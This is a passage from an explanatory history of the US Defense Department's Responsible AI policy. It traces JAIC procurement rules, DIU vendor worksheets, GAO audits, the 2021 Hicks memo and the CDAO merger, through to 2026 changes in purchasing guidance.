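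The requirement is weak because "demonstrate" is vague. A company preparing helicopter repair records might list the units that supplied them, show which units were missing and estimate how much the gaps would distort a forecast. Another might submit two pages of assurances. Both could argue that they had done the task, especially given the "and/or". The JAIC did not announce a minimum standard or any penalty for a poor demonstration. Clear instructions were especially important because the JAIC was encouraging start-ups to bid. It had received almost 400 questions about a draft of the RFP and had relaxed the experience requirements for newcomers.

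### The procurement pilot and Tradewind

The JAIC announced a Responsible AI procurement pilot on 27 July 2021. It planned to develop purchasing protocols and test them through Tradewind, its programme for buying AI faster, and expected the results to inform clearer guidance. The announcement did not set terms for vendors. *JAIC Announces Responsible AI Procurement Pilot; Alka Patel Quoted* (Edwards, 2021) reports that Patel called such a process "essential for creating the necessary safeguards". She tied the pilot to the six tenets, or aims, for Responsible AI that the deputy secretary of defense had set in May, rather than to the section 235 briefing, which was due shortly after the announcement if the department kept to the timetable.

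The JAIC's partner was the Responsible AI Institute, a nonprofit that had worked on purchasing guidelines with the World Economic Forum. The institute's *Importance and Impact of Responsible Procurement of AI* describes the project as a "pilot of a procurement review process". The institute itself wanted to go further and make adherence to responsible AI principles "a prerequisite for bidding", so that a company without adequate safeguards could not compete. The JAIC is not known to have tried anything as strong, and it did not announce that it would adopt such a rule. The institute was also developing a certification for responsible AI, and it stood to gain if bidders needed one.

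At the department's 2021 AI symposium, the JAIC also announced a request for information through Tradewind. Agencies use such requests to gather ideas, and companies that respond take on no obligations. The JAIC wanted experts to suggest knowledge, tools and services that could help it carry out the six tenets.

In September 2022, more than a year after the pilot was announced, the Department of Defense still described the work as "identifying entry points" for Responsible AI in the purchasing process. Its fact sheet lists the request for information as an achievement but omits the pilot. Tradewind was making awards by then, so buyers were signing agreements while the JAIC and its successor were still deciding where in the process to address ethics. Tradewind's *Responsible AI* page reproduces the principles and the tenets but includes no terms for vendors. The pilot may have produced protocols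 that officials used internally, but the public record contains only the plan.

### The Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets

Another Pentagon office, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the military, was more open. It began working on the principles in March 2020 and published its guidelines in November 2021. They consist of worksheets for planning, development and deployment, with questions for vendors and officials about, for example, possible harms and how to measure errors. Since the department adopted the principles, vendors had been writing to DIU to ask how to fit their proposals to them.

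DIU's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* describes problems that arose when eleven vendors tried the worksheets that year. Some gave answers too short to assess. One feared revealing commercial secrets and was reluctant to explain how it checked for bias until DIU promised confidentiality and made clear that it wanted a description of the metrics, not the source code. Several companies could not tell whether the guidelines were law. The guidelines were not law, but a contract could require a company to complete the worksheets to DIU's satisfaction.

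Even then, completing them was a fairly modest obligation, because DIU regarded the process as successful if problems had "at least been surfaced and documented", even if no one had solved them. It wanted vendors to admit weaknesses without fear of legal trouble. That is a sensible way to get honest answers about a prototype, but it leaves someone else to decide what to do about an unsafe system.

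DIU's advice also applies to the JAIC's contracts. DIU recommended including the ethics work in the first statement of work, so that companies could plan and charge for it, and discussing it in the RFP, so that companies good at it could gain an advantage. Each worksheet took roughly two to six hours per stage, and longer for risky projects. DIU also reported that vendors with a solid grasp of responsible AI tended to perform better overall. The evidence is weak, since there were only 11 vendors and no published figures, but if the pattern holds, judging bids partly on ethics would have little downside for the department.

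Most vendors that reached deployment were slow or hesitant to tell the government how they would run and maintain their models "unless this is specifically required". The department often lacked the staff and tools to monitor deployed systems, so it relied on vendors to monitor themselves, and its customers rarely set aside money for monitoring. Voluntary worksheets prompted companies to talk during development, but contracts for deployed systems needed to specify the monitoring and pay for it.

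### Purchasing guidance since 2023

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023) reported that the department still had no department-wide guidance for acquiring AI, and found none specific to the Army, Navy or Air Force. An Army official told the auditors that commands could approach purchases as they saw fit. The acquisition office had been working on guidance but paused when the department set up the CDAO, and officials could not say when it would be finished. GAO found useful material in Tradewind's guides and DIU's worksheets, but classed them as informal resources, not policy.

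GAO had interviewed 13 companies about how they bought AI, and whether a system was ethical and responsible was one question among many, along with data rights, cost and testing. The finding still bears directly on the JAIC's work, because three years after the Joint Warfighting RFP, officials buying AI had no department-wide purchasing guidance on any of these matters.

The department accepted GAO's four recommendations but was slow to act on them. It published an AI adoption strategy in November 2023 that included some guidance, and by May 2025 it was reviewing a draft decision aid. GAO considered the department-wide recommendation partially addressed and the three for the services open. In April 2026, GAO added that the department was not systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases.

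Newer purchasing rules have different aims. In the January AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, Secretary Pete Hegseth redefined "Responsible AI" around objective answers and freedom from vendors' usage limits. He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days and to make objectivity a main criterion for choosing models. He also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. He did not mention the five principles, but because they are policy rather than statute, the board could presumably waive contract terms based on them. The legal commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”* argues that "any lawful use" terms shift risk management to the government. If a company cannot rule out unsuitable uses of its model, the department must.

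On 20 October 2026 the department finally issued standard wording for AI purchases. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that officials received a template for choosing what vendors must disclose, along with text for solicitations and contracts. They may adapt the wording but must comply with the White House directives behind it. The guidance is similar to what the JAIC had hoped to produce, except that it enforces the White House's principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in large language models. The White House's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) leaves agencies to decide whether other kinds of AI need the same terms, and it exempts models on national security systems, according to Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. A team buying software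 to forecast helicopter repairs would still have to write its own terms on bias, testing and shutting the system off.

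## The department-wide committee, the 2021 memo and the merger

Courses, model cards and contract terms reached only the people who worked with the JAIC. A policy for the whole Defense Department needed the cooperation of the armed services and many other offices, none of which took orders from the JAIC. So in March 2020, a month after the department adopted the principles, Patel's team set up a department-wide committee, the RAI Subcommittee.

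### A committee without powers of its own

About 50 people from all the major parts of the department joined the subcommittee and met every month through 2020, according to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Rivers reported in *JAIC Creates Subcommittee for DoD AI Ethics Oversight* that they included representatives of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and DARPA, the department's advanced research agency. Their job was to develop ethical and legal frameworks for buying and using AI, and to analyse risks so that AI programs could follow the principles.

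The subcommittee was at the bottom of a three-level structure, which GAO described in a March 2022 audit of the department's AI work. It belonged to the AI Working Group, which had nine subcommittees by late 2021. Above the Working Group was the AI Executive Steering Group, which the JAIC's director co-chaired. Published accounts of the subcommittee do not mention any power to issue rules or to approve or stop a system. It could draft a policy and send it upwards, but even the steering group was mainly advisory, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon elevates key AI governance body*.

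The steering group made some decisions, but they had limited effect. In March 2020 it approved a single definition of AI for the whole department. When GAO surveyed officials the following year, only 24% said they used it. Half used a newer definition from an act of Congress, although the department had officially kept the old one. Since the steering group could not get officials to agree on a definition of AI, a subcommittee two levels below it was unlikely to settle what responsible AI meant.

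Attendance may also have been a problem. An official from the Pentagon's intelligence and security office told GAO that the JAIC's subcommittees tended to discuss basic issues and that attendance by the services and defence agencies was poor. This was one person's view, and it did not single out the RAI Subcommittee. But the unclassified work that the surveyed defence intelligence organisations did with the JAIC mostly concerned the RAI Subcommittee and sharing lessons learned, so the group was at least active.

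The JAIC had known that it lacked authority since before the subcommittee existed. In *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study that the JAIC had requested, Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2019) drew on 59 interviews within the department and concluded that it had failed to give the JAIC "visibility, authorities, and resource commitments". In the sentence that Lamberth quoted for RSIS, they also wrote that the JAIC's lack of directive and budget authority "critically limits its ability to synchronise and coordinate" AI work across the department.

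RAND was concerned with spreading AI through the department, but the JAIC's lack of directive and budget authority also affected its work on ethics. With directive authority, the JAIC could have ordered every AI program to complete a harms analysis, and with budget authority it could have withheld money from programs that did not. Without either, it had to persuade the subcommittee's members, who then had to persuade their own offices.

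### A direct line to the deputy secretary

Congress dealt with part of the problem in the defence authorisation act for 2021. The act required the JAIC's director to report directly to the deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-ranking official, instead of the chief information officer for two years from 1 January 2021. Lamberth had called this "a necessary change" when it was in a House draft. The act also gave the JAIC some purchasing authority of its own. The center's budget grew from $89 million in 2019 to $278.2 million in 2021.

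The JAIC gained visibility and resources, but the new reporting line did not allow it to give orders to the armed services or control what they spent on AI. The main benefit was access to the deputy secretary, who could give such orders. Five months later Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, signed an order on Responsible AI.

### The Hicks memo

Hicks addressed her memo of 26 May 2021 to the department's senior leaders, the heads of its agencies and the commanders of its combatant commands. She reaffirmed the five principles and wrote that they covered AI "of any scale", for business as well as war. She then set out six tenets. The principles describe how AI systems and the people responsible for them should behave, while the tenets describe what the department has to build to make that happen. The U.S. Department of Defense memo names them as follows:

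1. RAI Governance. The department and each of its components need procedures for oversight and accountability, clear policies, and incentives to adopt them.
2. Warfighter Trust. Troops need training, and AI needs a testing framework that includes live monitoring, user feedback and measures of how confident an algorithm is. A mechanic who can see that a forecast is barely better than a guess knows to inspect the gearbox anyway.
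3. AI Product and Acquisition Lifecycle. Teams should have tools and guidance for managing risk throughout the life of a product, including its purchase.
4. Requirements Validation. Responsible AI should be part of the formal requirements for AI systems, including those that the Joint Requirements Oversight Council approves. This matters because developers and testers work from the requirements.
5. Responsible AI Ecosystem. The department should work with universities, companies, other agencies and allies, and promote shared international norms.
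6. AI Workforce. The department should recruit, train and keep people who understand Responsible AI.

Much of the memo resembles the JAIC's own plans. In its January 2021 review, the JAIC sorted its ethics work under people, processes, partnerships and policy, which correspond roughly to the memo's tenets on workforce, lifecycle, ecosystem and governance. Patel said in the same review that the department must look at "operating structures and organizational culture" as well as engineering, and Hicks used the same phrase. The JAIC had also announced plans for a "Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation document", and Hicks ordered a "Strategy & Implementation Pathway", with deadlines. The JAIC very probably helped draft the memo, and so got the deputy secretary to order work it could not have ordered itself.

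Hicks made the JAIC the department's coordinator for Responsible AI strategy, guidance and policy, and required other offices to join a new RAI Working Council. The three military departments, the Joint Staff, Special Operations Command and 13 other offices each had to name in writing a representative who was a colonel, Navy captain or civilian of similar rank. The list included the comptroller, the general counsel, the inspector general and the director of operational testing. The JAIC could approve further members.

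The memo set four tasks for the JAIC to coordinate through the council.

| Task | Deadline | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the members and train them, using the Champions pilot as a basis | Names by 9 June 2021, training within the next 30 days | The council formed; no training results announced |
| Write the RAI Pathway, with actions, timelines and, where applicable, metrics | First version by 24 August, final version by 23 October | Hicks signed it in June 2022 |
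| Recommend how to build Responsible AI into purchasing | Report by 23 September | None announced; in September 2022 the department was still "identifying entry points" |
| Plan how to develop Responsible AI experts and a workforce with basic knowledge of the subject | Presentation by 1 October | None announced |

Hicks did not mention the RAI Subcommittee in her memo, so she neither abolished it nor gave it a role. The two groups overlapped for a time, because the intelligence organisations were still describing their work with the subcommittee when GAO surveyed them between June and October 2021. They probably also shared some members, since both drew on the same parts of the department. Most likely, the council took over drafting policy while the subcommittee carried on as a wider forum.

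The council had more formal backing. Its members had written appointments, a list of things to produce and an order from the deputy secretary. But a colonel can't normally commit an entire armed service to a policy, and the council's job was still to draft and recommend, with Hicks making the final decision.

### Missed deadlines and a vacant post

The JAIC was behind before Hicks set her deadlines. The six-month target it had given FedScoop for a guide to the principles passed around February 2021. That January, Patel had defended a slower approach, saying "understanding has to occur across the Department before we can put out policy" if the policy was to have much effect. She also wanted to leave the services some autonomy in how they carried it out. Both aims were sensible for an office that depended on goodwill. Hicks then allowed five months for the final RAI Pathway, but it took almost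 thirteen.

Patel left the JAIC on 1 October 2021, three weeks before the final version was due. "There is still much more to do," she wrote in a LinkedIn post that Johnson reported for MeriTalk. The passages he quoted do not give a reason for her departure or mention the RAI Pathway. Her departure may have slowed the work, but there is no direct evidence that it did, and it is not publicly known whether the council had met its August deadline before she left. Reconciling the views of 18 offices could have caused a delay by itself, and so could the reorganisation that began in December.

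Her job had no permanent holder for months, and Sunmin Kim, the JAIC's policy lead, filled in. In January 2022 the JAIC created a new post, head of "AI assurance", to oversee both Responsible AI and testing. An organisation chart from the previous October had listed the two as separate units (JAIC, 2021). The new post went to Pinelis, who had announced in December that she was leaving as head of testing. She would hold it part-time while also working as chief AI engineer at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, according to DefenseScoop's *JAIC creates new position for ‘AI assurance’*.

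There was a good argument for combining testing and Responsible AI. Pinelis had long wanted to turn ethical requirements into tests, and she now wanted to add other kinds of evidence, including mathematical proofs and qualitative arguments. She said soldiers, purchasing officials and allies need different evidence before they will trust a system. But the chiefs of testing and Responsible AI who were supposed to report to her had not yet been hired. She was working part-time, and the department's main document on Responsible AI was overdue.

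Diane Staheli, the permanent successor, came from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where she had led research on human-centred AI. She had master's degrees in software engineering and human factors, the study of how people interact with technology. FedScoop's *Pentagon names new chief of responsible artificial intelligence* reports that she took over nearly nine months after Patel left. The CDAO later wrote in *RAI Chief Diane Staheli* that she "spearheaded this important document to publication". She can fairly take credit for getting it signed, but she had arrived only weeks earlier, so others must have done most of the drafting.

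### The auditors' findings

GAO's March 2022 audit came out during this gap. The auditors examined the department's 2018 AI strategy and nine related strategies and plans, most of them from 2019 and 2020. They found that six of the nine fully included a commitment to ethical values, two partly did and one did not.

The 2018 strategy passed this easy test by making leadership in military ethics and AI safety one of its strategic areas. But only one of the nine related documents fully set out activities, milestones and performance measures, and none fully covered risk. A Navy official explained that the service had too few AI systems in use to have the data it needed to determine risk. That is a fair reason for not giving numbers, but a project team can list what might go wrong before it fields a system.

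The auditors also found that the department had not fully defined the JAIC's role within its own committee structure. Officials from 20 of the 39 organisations surveyed told GAO that unclear roles and responsibilities made it harder to work together on AI. In October 2021 the department expected to finish drafting an AI directive within 90 days, but it had no date for issuing it. A senior JAIC official doubted that the committee structure was the best way to encourage cooperation, because it did not ensure that other offices worked with the JAIC.

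These findings concern AI in general, but they help explain the difficulties with ethics. Even if a subcommittee agrees that somebody must review a risky system, the review will not happen if nobody knows whose job it is. The department accepted all seven of GAO's recommendations, but said it would wait until the new CDAO was fully operational to plan how to carry out several of them, including one to define roles.

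Lamberth wrote the same month, in RSIS's *Putting Principles into Practice* (2022), that the application of Responsible AI was "still at a nascent stage". She was more encouraged than the auditors, because the department's leaders kept returning to the subject and DIU had published its guidelines. She also listed the Working Council among the bodies still trying to turn the 2021 memo into concrete guidance nine months after Hicks signed it.

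### The merger into the CDAO

On 8 December 2021 Hicks ordered the department to create a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO). The new office brought together the JAIC, the Defense Digital Service and the office of the chief data officer. The aim was to make one senior official responsible for data, AI and digital tools. The CDAO began work on 1 February 2022 and reached full operating capability on 1 June, according to Nextgov's *With New Hires, Pentagon’s AI Office Reaches Full Operating Capability* (2022). A senior JAIC official told GAO that the department intended to shut the JAIC down formally by the end of the fiscal year, in September.

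Like the JAIC, the CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary, an arrangement Congress had required for only two years. It also inherited more than 20 working groups and other forums. Margaret Palmieri, the deputy chief, told FedScoop that the office wanted to simplify them and bring them under one council. The CDAO Governing Council replaced the AI Executive Steering Group. Craig Martell, the first CDAO, chaired it, and its members were at the level of four-star generals and admirals, one rank higher than before.

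Greg Allen, who had been the JAIC's director of strategy and policy before moving to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, welcomed the higher rank as the "clearest sign yet" that leaders took the work seriously. But he also asked which issues the council would decide rather than advise on. He said an advisory body had been appropriate while the JAIC was small and young, but it was time to go further.

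Palmieri did not have a firm answer. She said the CDAO was ready to make any decisions that the deputy secretary wanted to delegate, which implies that the question, an important one for Responsible AI, was still open. If the Army wanted to field a targeting tool and the CDAO thought the testing inadequate, a council with the power to decide could stop the Army. An advisory council could only tell Hicks about the disagreement, and she might have many other reasons to let the Army go ahead. Four-star members would at least have the rank to act within their own services if the council persuaded them.

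### The RAI Pathway and what became of it

The CDAO (2022) announced on 22 June that Hicks had signed the RAI Pathway. Although it appeared under the new office, much of it came from the JAIC's work. The Working Council that the JAIC had coordinated wrote it, as the Department of Defense's *Responsible AI (RAI) Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022) acknowledges, and Hicks had required the council to base it on the six tenets. Like Patel, the *Pathway* argues that ethics need not slow the department down, because removing "uncertainty and hesitancy" "enables us to move faster".

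The biggest advance came when the council divided the work into specific tasks and assigned responsibility for them. This answered the auditors' complaint about unclear roles, at least for Responsible AI. The tasks continued several of the JAIC's projects. Staheli's team worked with Tradewind on the purchasing tasks, planned a Responsible AI curriculum for the whole department, and began to look for technical tools for developers. The Working Council continued, with a formal place in the new arrangements.

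The authority problem also continued. In December 2022, six months after Hicks signed the RAI Pathway, Staheli said the CDAO's role was to "synchronize and coordinate" the work, almost the same words RAND had used for what the JAIC struggled to do without more power. Her team was still working out which tools people needed. One of its tasks was to define performance metrics. Staheli wanted to count completed tasks, but also "to know if our work is having an impact", and she expected to have enough data to analyse after a year.

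The RAI Pathway's authority came from a deputy secretary's signature, so later leaders could change the policy without asking Congress. Hegseth did so in his January 2026 AI strategy, which redefined "Responsible AI". His new board can waive requirements not set by law, presumably including any that come from the RAI Pathway. The Working Council had been told to recommend, by September 2021, how to build Responsible AI into purchasing. When the department eventually issued standard wording for AI purchases, its purpose was to enforce the White House's principles for large language models.
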